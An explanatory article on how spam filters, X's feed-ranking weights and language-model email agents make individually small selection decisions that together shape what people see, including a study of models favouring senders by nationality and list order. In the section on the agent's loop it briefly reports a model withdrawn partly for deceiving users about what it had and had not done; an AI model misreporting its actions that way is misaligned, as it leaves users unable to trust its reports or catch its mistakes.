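# How small automated filtering decisions add up to control over what people see

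## Why a single filtering decision looks harmless

An automated filter is any system that decides, without a person approving each case, whether someone sees an item or how prominently it appears. Examples include spam filters, the software that orders posts in a social media feed, and email agents, which use a language model to read a person's mail and sort, summarise, answer or archive it. These systems make a great many decisions, almost all of which are trivial on their own.

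Suppose a reader signs up for a weekly gardening newsletter and usually opens it. One week the publisher moves to a new mail server that a spammer had used a month earlier. The reader's mail provider has a rule that treats mail from that server as suspect, so the issue goes to the spam folder. At worst the reader misses an article on pruning. Now suppose the provider runs the same rule on a billion inboxes and, on a given day, hides a wanted message in one of every thousand. No single decision is worse than the one about the gardening newsletter, but a million people miss a message that day. Most of them miss a newsletter, but a few miss an invoice, a job offer or the date of a hospital appointment, because the rule depends on the server and not on how much the message matters to the recipient.

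### Two kinds of error

The newsletter in the spam folder is a false positive, a wanted item that the filter hides, blocks or demotes. A false negative is an unwanted item that the filter lets through, such as an advertisement for counterfeit watches. The names follow medical usage, where a positive result means the test indicates disease. For a spam filter, a positive is a message it marks as junk.

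Anyone who runs a spam filter has to accept that it will sometimes block wanted mail (a false positive) and sometimes let junk through (a false negative). Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists the signals Gmail uses: the sending machine's network address, the sender's domain, whether a bulk sender has proved its identity, and what users do with the mail they get. None of these reveals whether a particular person wants a particular message, because the same sale announcement is junk to one customer and welcome to another. A filter could avoid one kind of error entirely by letting everything through or blocking everything, but it would be useless, so the owner has to pick a cutoff in between.

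The right cutoff depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a message has probability *p* of being junk, and hiding a wanted message does *k* times as much harm as showing a junk one. The expected harm is then *p* if the filter shows the message and *k*(1 − *p*) if it hides it, so hiding is better only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the two errors are equally bad, the filter should hide any message that is more likely than not to be junk. If hiding a wanted message is nine times as bad, the cutoff rises to 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 99%.

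For ordinary junk, people usually take *k* to be well above one. A reader can delete an unwanted advertisement in a second, but doesn't know to look for a message that the filter has hidden. The advertisement also does little harm at most, while the harm from a missing message depends on what was in it. Google (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, gave bank statements, ticket receipts and confirmation codes as examples of mail that senders and users had trouble with. The reasoning reverses for dangerous mail. One message that tricks a reader into giving up a bank password can do far more harm than a lost newsletter, so the owner has good reason to hide such mail on weaker evidence.

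According to the same post, spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. These figures are old, and the first is a share of inbox mail rather than of all spam sent, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how Google weighs one error against the other. At a rate of 0.05%, or one wanted message in 2,000, someone who gets 20 wanted messages a day would lose about one every hundred days and might never find out.

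The stakes of a decision depend on how much good or harm it could do and how likely that harm is. By this measure, a spam filter's decision about one message has low stakes, because the likely harm is tiny and serious harm is very unlikely. Formal definitions of "low-stakes" differ, however, on what to count.

Some filters rank items instead of removing them, ordering them so that people are likely to see some and unlikely to see others. A post in three-hundredth place is still in the feed for anyone who scrolls that far. This makes errors harder to identify, because the software never rejects the post and only places it lower than it might have. Triage is the sorting of incoming messages by how soon, or whether, a person should see them. Google's AI Inbox, announced in January 2026 in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, does this for email. It infers who matters to a user from signals such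 as how often the user writes to them, and it moves items like a bill due tomorrow to the top. Google calls what it filters out "clutter". A misjudged message may still be in the mailbox, but the user has less reason to open it.

### The gatekeeper

Social scientists studied small acts of selection long before email. In the 1940s the psychologist Kurt Lewin looked at how food reached American family tables in wartime. Food moved along channels from a shop or garden towards the kitchen, and at certain points somebody, usually the housewife, decided whether it went further. Lewin called that person a gatekeeper and suggested that news travels in a similar way. David Manning White recounts in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964, first published in 1950) that Lewin thought a gate could be run either by a person or group with the power to decide or by impartial rules.

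To study the first sort, White persuaded the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest to keep every news agency dispatch he rejected during one week of February 1949. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, chose the national and international news for about 30,000 families. When each night's pages were finished, he went through the rejected copy and wrote on each piece why he had not used it. About 12,400 column inches came in that week, and the paper printed 1,297, roughly a tenth.

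Nearly half of the 1,333 reasons in White's tally, 640 of them, were lack of space or late arrival. In another 423, Mr. Gates dismissed the story itself as dull, trivial, overdone or objectionable, with notes such as "Propaganda" and "He's too Red". Most of these rejections would have seemed unremarkable to an observer. White considered their combined effect and concluded that an editor in this position ensures that a community hears as fact only what the editor believes to be true. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one editor's week, and White made it conditional on Mr. Gates being typical.

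One evening that week, three competing news agencies sent Mr. Gates the same story, and he rejected it each time. It reported that Cardinal Samuel Stritch had criticised the agencies for not telling readers about restrictions on reporters at a trial abroad. The episode is relevant to automated filters because having three suppliers did not help Mr. Gates's readers when all the copy went through one editor.

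Readers did have some protection because many other editors were also choosing stories. The United States had about 1,780 daily newspapers at the time, and a story that offended Mr. Gates might please an editor in the next city. But this protection was limited because many editors' selections partly duplicated one another. Most of the papers were in smaller cities and depended on a single wire service that someone else had already edited. White also reports that when Walter Gieber studied 16 Wisconsin wire editors in 1956, he found that they were passive and did not critically examine what the wire brought in.

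An automated rule copies a decision much more widely. It applies to every mailbox the provider runs, and a change to it can take effect everywhere at about the same time. Personalization reduces this uniformity somewhat. Google said in 2015 that its filter could learn that one neighbour loves weekly newsletters and another loathes them, but a single company still designs the system that learns those preferences.

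Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how volunteer organisations built the first email blocklists, shared lists of senders, servers or web links that mail systems treat as suspect. Any mail operator could subscribe, the criteria for listing were fairly open, and senders could argue against being listed. From the mid-2000s, providers moved to classifiers, programs that learn to recognise spam from large volumes of mail. By the 2010s, the decisions of a few large providers, including Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, had gradually become the standard for whose mail got through, and these providers didn't tell senders why a message had failed.

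Over the same period, the amount of spam reaching people's inboxes fell sharply. Gamba and colleagues do not claim to know whether that improvement required removing the older ways to challenge decisions. Central control also makes repair easier in one respect, because an engineer who finds a bad rule can correct it for every user at once, which nobody could have done for 1,780 editors.

Gatekeeping researchers have recently begun studying AI agents too. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) gave 50 journalism tasks to four agent designs that all ran on the same language model. In the one design whose choices they could follow from stage to stage, the agent rejected 71.7% of its sources, a rate they liken to the selectivity of human gatekeepers. That rate isn't evidence of harm, since most of an editor's work is discarding material. It matters more that some of the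 other designs filtered sources inside layers of software, so a researcher who wanted to repeat White's study on those agents would have no rejected copy to examine.

### How large the systems are

Google says Gmail has 3 billion users. In a November 2022 post, *5 scams to watch out for this holiday season*, the company said it was stopping nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, more than 99.9% of the spam, phishing (messages that impersonate someone to steal from the reader) and malware sent to its users.

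The largest feeds have audiences of similar size. *Meta Reports Second Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026) reports that an average of 3.60 billion people used Meta's apps each day in June, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives a third-quarter figure of 3.64 billion. These totals include Messenger and WhatsApp as well as Facebook and Instagram, so they overstate how many people read a ranked feed each day.

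European law provides a rare count of individual decisions. Online platforms must file a statement of reasons each time they restrict a user's content, and the European Commission publishes the statements in a database. In September 2026 the database's front page showed about 3.8 billion statements for the preceding 180 days, or about 21 million a day, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. According to *EU DSA*, a monthly breakdown of the same records, a few marketplaces, rather than social media platforms, dominate the volumes, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The count excludes ordinary ranking, because platforms do not have to report placing a post low in a feed when they predict little interest in it.

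Platforms reverse some of these decisions when users appeal. Digital Policy Alert, in *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, gives the Commission's figures for the law's first two years: users lodged 165 million appeals with the platforms, and 30% succeeded, or about 50 million. People appeal only decisions that they know about and think are mistaken. The reader whose newsletter went to spam, for example, received no notice and did not appeal. The 30% is therefore not an error rate for all filtering decisions.

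### Three routes from small to large

Small decisions can add up by three routes, which are volume, shared causes, and effects that build over time.

Even a small error rate produces many errors when a filter handles enough messages. If each of Gmail's 3 billion users received 20 wanted messages a day, and the filter hid 0.05% of them, it would hide 30 million wanted messages every day. The 20 is an assumption, and the 0.05% is a ceiling that Google gave in 2015, so the true number may be much lower. The benefits add up too. The filter stops billions of junk messages, and each one it stops spares somebody a moment's irritation, so a large total of errors does not by itself make a filter harmful on balance.

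Correlated errors occur together because they share a cause, such as one rule, one blocklist or one model, and they can all fall on the same people. If errors were random, each sender would lose a little mail and none would lose much more than another. Gamba and colleagues recall that some early blocklists covered whole ranges of network addresses, shutting out entire regions or providers along with the spammers, which critics called "digital redlining". An honest business in such a range could have its mail blocked by every subscriber to the list at once, even if the list's overall error rate was low.

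Effects build over time when one filtering decision changes the evidence for the next. Kumaran explains that Gmail's filters learn from what users do, including when they mark a message as spam or signal that they want a sender's mail in the inbox. A newsletter in the spam folder gets fewer readers, so fewer people can vouch for it, which could make the next issue more likely to be filtered too. Kumaran does not describe such a loop in Gmail, and users counteract it when they rescue messages from the spam folder. A similar loop could occur in feeds, because they rank posts partly by how long people look at them and how often they share them, and a post that nobody sees gets neither attention nor shares.

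We can therefore judge a filter by its individual decisions or by its aggregate effect, meaning the combined effect of all the decisions that one rule, model or system makes over a stated period. The decision about the gardening newsletter has very low stakes, and so does almost every other decision the same rule makes, but the aggregate effect may be small or very large. The question is whether the individual decisions or the aggregate effect should determine how much care the filter needs, and at what point its influence over what people see becomes control.

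## How spam filters and feeds decide what is shown

The gardening newsletter goes through several checks before it reaches a folder, and different people control them. The publisher, blocklist maintainers, other subscribers and the mail provider can all change the result. A post in a social media feed goes through similar steps, but one company runs nearly all of them.

### Checking the sender

Email's original design gave a receiving server no way to confirm who had sent a message, so anyone could put a bank's address in the From line. Providers now use three standards to check. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the machine delivering the message is on that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature to each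 message. The receiving server uses a matching key from the domain's public records to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

Neither SPF nor DKIM verifies the address that the reader sees. SPF tests a return address that mail programs usually hide, and any domain can add its own valid DKIM signature. A fraudster could pass both checks with a newly bought domain and still show a bank's address in the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of the standard that closes this gap. Under DMARC, a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner can also publish a preference for whether receivers should do nothing special with mail that fails, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

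The receiving provider doesn't have to follow that preference. As Herr and Levine explain, some legitimate mail fails the checks. A server that forwards mail, for instance, won't be on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature. Passing the checks doesn't mean anyone wants the message, either. Spammers can authenticate their own domains, and so can a fraudster who registers a name that looks almost identical to the bank's.

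Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use SPF or DKIM. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders need both, plus a DMARC record. A sender that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, even once, is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

Suppose the newsletter has 8,000 Gmail subscribers and the publisher forgets to add its new server to the SPF list. Gmail may put the issue in the spam folder, delay it or refuse it. If Gmail delays or refuses the issue, it sends the publisher an error code identifying the failed check, and the publisher can correct the list and resend the issue. Gmail doesn't tell subscribers about a refused message, but they can use the "Show original" command to see the results of all three checks for any message that arrives.

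### Blocklists and reputation

Even if the publisher had updated its list and the issue passed authentication, a blocklist might still include the new server's network address because of the spammer who used it a month ago. Gamba and colleagues name Spamhaus and SpamCop as the best-known of the early lists. A mail server can look up an address on such a list while the sender is still connected. Other lists contain web domains, so a filter can also look up the links in a message.

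A blocklist's maintainers decide which addresses to list, and each mail operator decides how to treat mail from those addresses. One operator may refuse all of it, while another counts the listing as one piece of evidence among many. A publisher whose address is listed can ask the maintainers to remove it. This helps future issues get through, but it doesn't deliver the one already blocked. Readers usually can't see that a blocklist was involved.

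Large providers also keep their own records on senders. Google rates the reputation of senders' domains and network addresses as bad, low, medium or high, and shows senders these ratings in its *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. Gmail rarely marks mail from senders with a high rating as spam, but it rejects or marks as spam almost all mail from senders with a bad rating.

Reader complaints strongly affect the rating. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. Delivery suffers once the rate passes 0.1%. A sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with a delivery problem until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

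If 1,000 subscribers find a newsletter issue in their inboxes and three report it as spam, those three can make it harder for the other 997 to get the next one. Their complaints may be good evidence that others don't want the newsletter either, since many people delete unwanted mail without reporting it. The three may also have forgotten they had subscribed. Google publishes the thresholds for senders, but a reader who clicks "report spam" doesn't see how the click affects other people's mail.

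### Estimating the chance that a message is junk

A classifier combines the evidence into a single estimate. The large providers keep the details of their classifiers private, but the naive Bayes filter, an older and simpler method, shows how such a combination works.

The calculation starts with the odds that a message is junk before the filter has looked at it. Suppose half of the mail that reaches this stage is junk, so the odds are 1 to 1. For each signal in the message, the filter divides how common the signal is in junk by how common it is in wanted mail, and multiplies the odds by the result. With invented figures, the newsletter might look like this:

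| Signal | Share of junk that has it | Share of wanted mail that has it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sale" in the subject line | 12% | 3% | × 4 |
| A shortened web link | 20% | 4% | × 5 |
| A server that recently sent spam | 30% | 2% | × 15 |
| A sender whose mail this reader usually opens | 1% | 20% | ÷ 20 |

The odds of spam are now 4 × 5 × 15 ÷ 20, or 15 to 1, which is a probability of 15/16, or about 94%. If a spammer had not used the server before, the same newsletter would have odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

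The method is "naive" because it assumes that the signals are independent within each kind of mail, but they often overlap. If nearly every message about a sale also has a shortened link, the link adds almost no information and the filter shouldn't multiply by 5. The odds would then be 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Modern classifiers can learn such overlaps from data, but the provider still has to choose the score at which the filter hides a message.

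A cutoff of 90% sends the newsletter to the spam folder. This cutoff suits a provider that considers hiding a wanted message nine times as bad as showing a junk one (*k* = 9). A cutoff of 99%, which suits a provider that considers it 99 times as bad (*k* = 99), sends the newsletter to the inbox.

The same change affects all other messages with similar scores. Suppose a filter scores 5,000 wanted messages and 5,000 junk messages. The table shows invented but consistent results for three cutoffs. One unit of total harm equals the harm of showing one junk message.

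| Cutoff | Wanted messages hidden | Junk messages shown | Total harm if *k* = 1 | Total harm if *k* = 9 | Total harm if *k* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 30 | 350 | 380 | 620 | 3,320 |
| 99% | 5 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 1,045 | 1,495 |

Raising the cutoff from 90% to 99% saves 25 wanted messages and lets through 650 more junk ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on *k*. The provider picks the cutoff for everyone and doesn't normally publish it. A reader can override the result for one sender, for example with a rule that keeps the newsletter out of spam, but can't make Gmail's filter more cautious in general.

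### Inbox, tab, spam folder or rejection

A provider can set several spam score cutoffs to decide what happens to a message, rejecting only those above the highest. Gmail also sorts the mail it accepts into tabs such as Promotions. A newsletter there is still in the mailbox, and the reader can move it to the main tab, but someone who never opens Promotions won't notice it.

Rejection is the worst outcome for the reader, who can't recover the message, but it gives the sender the most information, because Google returns a code and a reason with each rejection. The sender gets no such notice when a message goes to the spam folder, where the reader has 30 days to retrieve it before Gmail deletes it. So the publisher may find out within minutes that one issue was rejected, but never learn that a thousand copies of another went to spam.

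Gmail can also defer a message, which means temporarily refusing it so that the sender has to try again. According to Spam Resource (2026), a blog about email delivery, Google advises these senders to stop for 15 minutes, send one test message and, if it gets through, stay below the earlier limit for 24 hours before slowly increasing the volume. A day's delay does no harm to an article on pruning, but it makes a login code that expires in ten minutes useless, even though the filter never classified the code as junk.

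### How complaints affect later mail

Complaints about one issue of a newsletter make later issues more likely to go to spam, and Gmail's own filtering decisions may have the same effect. In its advice on reputation, Google counts a message as spam if a recipient reports it or Gmail flags it automatically. A wrongly filtered newsletter could therefore count against its publisher even if nobody complains. Google doesn't reveal how much weight the automatic flags carry, so the size of this effect is unknown.

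When a reader marks a message as "not spam", Google counts it as if it had gone straight to the inbox. People are more likely to mark a missing ticket this way than a newsletter.

The loop can also mislead the publisher. The complaint rate on Google's dashboard covers only mail that reached the inbox, because people rarely report a message that is already in spam. Google warns that a high rate may suddenly drop to zero when Gmail has begun sending much of the mail to spam. A publisher who watched only that figure would mistake the worsening problem for an improvement.

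### Choosing posts for a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than other large platforms, so its "For You" feed is a useful example. X (2026) describes the version released in May, and the company added the working weights in August. Suppose a local newspaper posts a report about a school closure, and a reader in the town who doesn't follow the paper opens the app.

The software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the reader follows. To find others, it converts the reader's past activity and each available post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers match the reader's most closely. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that this stage collected about 1,700 posts for each timeline in an older version of the code, from 2025. If the school report isn't among the candidates, it can't appear, however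 much the reader would have cared about it.

The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts that come from muted accounts or contain muted words. The reader controls the mutes and can reverse them at any time. X sets the other limits, and the reader doesn't see the list of candidate posts or what is missing from it.

### Predicting what the reader will do

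Next, a neural network estimates how likely the reader is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. The actions include clicking, replying, liking, reposting, watching a video and lingering on the post, as well as blocking the author, reporting the post and choosing "not interested". The network scores each post separately, so the school report's score doesn't depend on which other posts are candidates.

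A company's choice of which reactions to predict affects what people see. Gamba and colleagues recount how YouTube changed its main target from clicks to viewing time around 2011 and 2012. Targeting clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewing time better indicated that people found a video worth finishing. Longer viewing also gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements. Both reasons may explain the change, and researchers still disagree about whether viewing time measures satisfaction or only how engrossing a video is.

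### Combining the predictions

X multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + (weight of a like × probability of a like) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights X published in August 2026 lower the reply weight to 5.0. The table below applies both reply weights to three imaginary posts and keeps the other two weights at their 2023 values.

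| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument about parking | 5% | 1% | 8% | 0.725 | 0.30 |
| The report on the school closure | 3% | 5% | 30% | 0.605 | 0.35 |
| A photograph of a puppy | 1% | 8% | 60% | 0.515 | 0.43 |

The higher weight puts the argument first and the puppy last, and the lower weight reverses the order. The posts and the predictions about the reader are the same in both cases, and only the weight X gives to replies has changed.

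Changing a weight doesn't always have such a large effect. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it on posts about the 2024 American election. When they switched to the 2026 weights, the order of the posts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings. One likely reason is that posts that attract many replies also tend to attract likes and reposts, whereas the three posts in the table differ sharply.

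Adding the predictions together may matter more than the exact weights. In a sum, many expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable websites, which attract more quick reactions and fewer replies than other posts with the same total engagement. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they simulated, 74.3% widened the gap in favour of unreliable sources. They then tried a rule that reduced a post's whole score when its predicted replies or quotes were low. That cut the unreliable posts' share of views by about 5% to 8% at the middle and upper settings they tested. These results come from simulated users, so they are better evidence of how the formula behaves than of what would happen on X.

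Unwelcome reactions have negative weights, sometimes very large ones. Peter Mick, who comments on each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December, when a like was worth 0.708. At those December weights, a 1% predicted chance of "not interested" cancels a 79% predicted chance of a like. Because the penalty depends on the model's prediction, a post can be ranked lower even if the reader never taps "not interested".

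### Applying the final rules

X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found a default multiplier of 0.75 for posts from unfollowed accounts, but X could override it with a value that isn't in the published code. At 0.75, the school report's score would fall from 0.35 to about 0.26, which is below the parking argument's score if the reader follows the account that posted the argument.

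After choosing the highest-scoring posts, the software applies a final filter, removing any that X has labelled as deleted, spam, violent or otherwise unsuitable. These posts won't appear however far the reader scrolls.

People who write posts respond to these rules. Within days of the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice on working within the system. In November, X added labels for posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to Mick, a labelled post is supposed to lose the points for the reactions it fishes for, but the public code lacks one of the switches, so outsiders can't confirm that the penalty is active.

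Bekavac and Mayer ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's August release filled some gaps with the weights and the visibility filters. X also planned a tool to show users whether it had restricted their account or posts, according to the Hungarian PCWPlus report *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. The tool would help the newspaper more than the reader, who still wouldn't know that the school report existed.

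European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, so readers there can avoid personalised ranking. Correcting a single ranking decision is much harder. Bekavac and Mayer describe a filter in the 2025 code that dropped posts more than 48 hours old. If the school report didn't reach its audience in those two days, a higher score on the third day wouldn't have helped.

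### How clicks change the next feed

The network bases its predictions mainly on what the reader has done before. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes among the signals it uses. Suppose the reader replies to the argument about parking, and the model raises its estimated chance of a reply to the next post of that kind from 5% to 8%. With a reply weight of 5.0, the post's score rises from 0.30 to 0.45, which ranks it above the puppy post. The published list has one prediction for replies, whatever their tone, so a reader who replied only to object may be shown more posts like it.

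Readers can weaken the loop by muting words or choosing "not interested". X can also test posts that the loop would otherwise leave out. Mick reports that X may show strangers a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers, at around the sixteenth place in their feeds. If enough of them react, the post is more likely to appear in other people's feeds.

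## How email agents sort, summarise and skip messages

An email agent handles the mail left after the provider has rejected some messages and put others in the spam folder. It decides which of these messages the reader will hear about. Unlike a spam filter, it can recognise a deadline in a message and draft a reply. It can also show the reader a one-sentence summary instead of the message, so the reader may never open the original.

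### The agent's loop

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in and produces text, and an ordinary program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as "fetch the unread mail" or "archive message 14". The model works only with the text it is given, called its context window, which has a limited length. During a task, the window holds the user's instructions, the messages fetched so far and a record of earlier steps.

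Suppose a reader tells an agent, "Every morning, tell me what needs my attention and archive the rest." Sixty messages arrive overnight, including one from a hospital that moves the reader's appointment from Thursday to Tuesday.

The program first fetches a batch of messages from the mail service, perhaps the 50 newest unread ones in the inbox. If the hospital's message is the 51st or in the spam folder, or if the reader has already opened it by accident on a phone, the model never receives it.

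The model then reads each message alongside the user's instructions and gives it a label such as "urgent", "can wait" or "ignore". The user's only criterion is the phrase "needs my attention", so the model has to work out which messages that covers. Hospitals often send appointment notices from a no-reply address with a long standard footer, which makes them look like bulk mail.

Even with the right label, the model can leave the new date out of its summary. If the hospital gave the date in the ninth reply of a thread about parking and paperwork, a short list of key points might include the parking and omit the date. The reader would then think they had caught up on the thread.

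The agent may then archive the message or reply to it. The reader could still find an archived message by searching, but they have no reason to search for a change they haven't heard about. A reply can do more damage, because if the agent thanks the hospital and confirms Tuesday, the hospital will assume that the patient knows about the change.

Finally, the agent reports what it did. A list of everything it archived would let the reader catch mistakes, as long as the list is accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

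Small losses at each step add up. Suppose an important message has a 99% chance of getting through each of the five steps, and errors at different steps are independent. About 95% of important messages then reach the reader (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). Someone who is sent one important message a day would miss about 18 a year. But the agent would have a 70% chance of missing nothing in the first week, so it could easily look perfect in a short trial.

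### What the main products do

Thread summaries probably reach the most people. Google began offering them free to Gmail users in January 2026, starting in English in the United States. In November, Google (2026) extended them to work and school accounts for users aged 18 or over and switched them on by default. Users can turn them off, but Hawkins complained in June that this also removed the AI features in Docs, Sheets and Google's other work apps (*Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, 2026). Apple's Mail app can show a short summary in place of a message's opening lines, and Microsoft's Copilot summarises threads in Outlook.

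Google's AI Inbox does more of the sorting. According to 9to5Google, it lists tasks at the top, each linked to its source email, and puts less pressing matters in a section called "Topics to catch up on". It has far fewer users than Gmail as a whole. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reports that it reached work accounts in October but was still limited to English-speaking users in the United States, and that people with personal accounts needed a paid subscription. BusinessGhana's *Gmail debuts a personalized AI Inbox* reports that Google's Blake Barnes told reporters the traditional inbox would remain and users could switch between the two.

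OpenAI and Meta offer more general agents that can handle mail among other jobs. OpenAI launched Dots for paying ChatGPT users in September 2026. A Dot can take on an ongoing task and continue with it after the user closes the app. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, by 2 December the company had extended Dots to its Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that people can copy them into a conversation.

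When the journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot at the launch, it declined a radio programme's request because the time clashed with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Many people would be glad to have an agent do this, but some would rather move the other appointment, which they could do only if they heard about the request in time.

Meta's Muse, which also launched in September, can connect to a user's email and control it (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*). It drafts and sends messages once the user authorises the job, and a second agent, Sentinel, checks that it does nothing the user hasn't approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Meta opened Muse first to iPhone and Android users in the United States.

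Muse users can also give the agent its own email address and forward selected messages to it. Bell (2026) recommends this in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* as a way to avoid handing over a whole inbox. It also prevents the agent from hiding a message from its user, because the user has to find each one before forwarding it.

### Whose message an agent favours

An agent with room for only a few messages in a briefing has to prefer some senders to others. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) tested for such preferences by having five language models play a professor who receives email requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

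In a pilot, each model received one request at a time, from a person in either a richer or a poorer part of the world, and every model approved every request. The researchers then wrote prompts that each described two people who differed only in their country, and the model could help just one. One person came from one of 32 countries in the Global North, a label for mostly wealthy countries, and the other from one of 80 in the Global South, giving 2,560 pairs. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, for three resources and four academic ranks, for a total of 307,200 prompts across the five models.

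The table shows how often each model chose the person from the Global South. The two middle columns give medians across the 12 combinations of resource and rank, and the last column gives the mean over both orders.

| Model | Global North person listed first | Global South person listed first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
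| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% |

The three large commercial models favoured the Global South and the two small ones favoured the Global North. People can run the small models on a laptop or phone, which makes them attractive to anyone who doesn't want to send private mail to a cloud service. Two colleagues with the same mail could therefore get opposite results from their assistants, though neither had asked for a preference.

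The large models seem to have used the country as a rough guide to need. When a Global South country was ten times richer, the odds that a large model would choose its requester were nine to ten times lower. When the two countries had equal incomes, Claude chose the Global South person about 48% of the time, Gemini about 60% and GPT 35%. The small models still chose the Global South person only 11% to 13% of the time, so national income doesn't explain their preference.

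The order of the two names also had a large effect. Across all the models, listing the Global South person first multiplied the odds of a model choosing that person by 4.5, which would raise a 50% chance to about 82%. Llama was especially sensitive to order, choosing the first person listed in 75% of its answers. An email agent also reads messages in some order, usually by time of arrival, so a similar bias could favour whoever wrote last.

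Claude chose between the two people based only on nationality in nearly all of its answers. It picked neither in 3.3% of them, typically explaining that such a choice would be discriminatory.

In a second experiment, the four people competing were from the same country and differed only in academic rank. GPT picked the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets, but chose the tenured professor in 73% of decisions about the CV. The models hardly ever chose the undergraduate, and in 353 of the 355 cases where they did, the undergraduate was first in the list.

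These numbers don't measure how often a real email agent would treat a sender unfairly. The professor is fictional, all the prompts are in English, and each scenario uses a single template that tells the model to analyse both people before choosing. Real requests also differ in content, which might outweigh the sender's country, but AlDahoul and colleagues haven't yet tested this. GPT-4o is several generations old. The small models differ from the large ones in training as well as size, so the experiment can't identify what caused the reversal.

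In the pilot, the models treated everyone alike when a professor's agent could send a PDF to everyone who asked, and so had no reason to rank people. Preferences appeared as soon as the model had to leave somebody out. An auditor who looked at the decisions one at a time would have seen only approvals and missed those preferences. A morning briefing with room for five items out of sixty is closer to the situation where the model has to leave somebody out.

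People are biased too. In the earlier experiment with real emails that inspired this one, researchers were less likely to send a paywalled article to someone with a Nigerian or Pakistani name than to someone with a German name. A fair test would compare the agent's bias with that of the person whose email it handles.

### What an agent discards before reading

Kraishan and colleagues studied news-gathering agents and could follow the selection process throughout in only one design. For each task, that agent found an average of 15 sources, opened about 6.8 of them to extract the full text, and cited 4.2. It therefore dropped more than half of the sources before reading them in full.

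An email agent that judges messages by sender and subject line would save time in the same way, but it could miss an important sentence in the body. The news agent also favoured established sources, citing 64% of the high-authority sources it found, 42% of general news sources and 18% of personal blogs. This is sensible for checking facts, but an email agent that did the same might rank a bank's routine notice above a message from a stranger with a real problem.

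Discarding more sources did not make the answers worse. The agent design that cited the fewest sources, 2.5 per task, had the highest accuracy at 84.7%, compared with 75.5% for the design that cited the most. But the differences in accuracy among the four designs were not statistically significant, so they don't show that heavy filtering helps. For each design, at most 8% of reports explicitly stated what the agent had failed to find.

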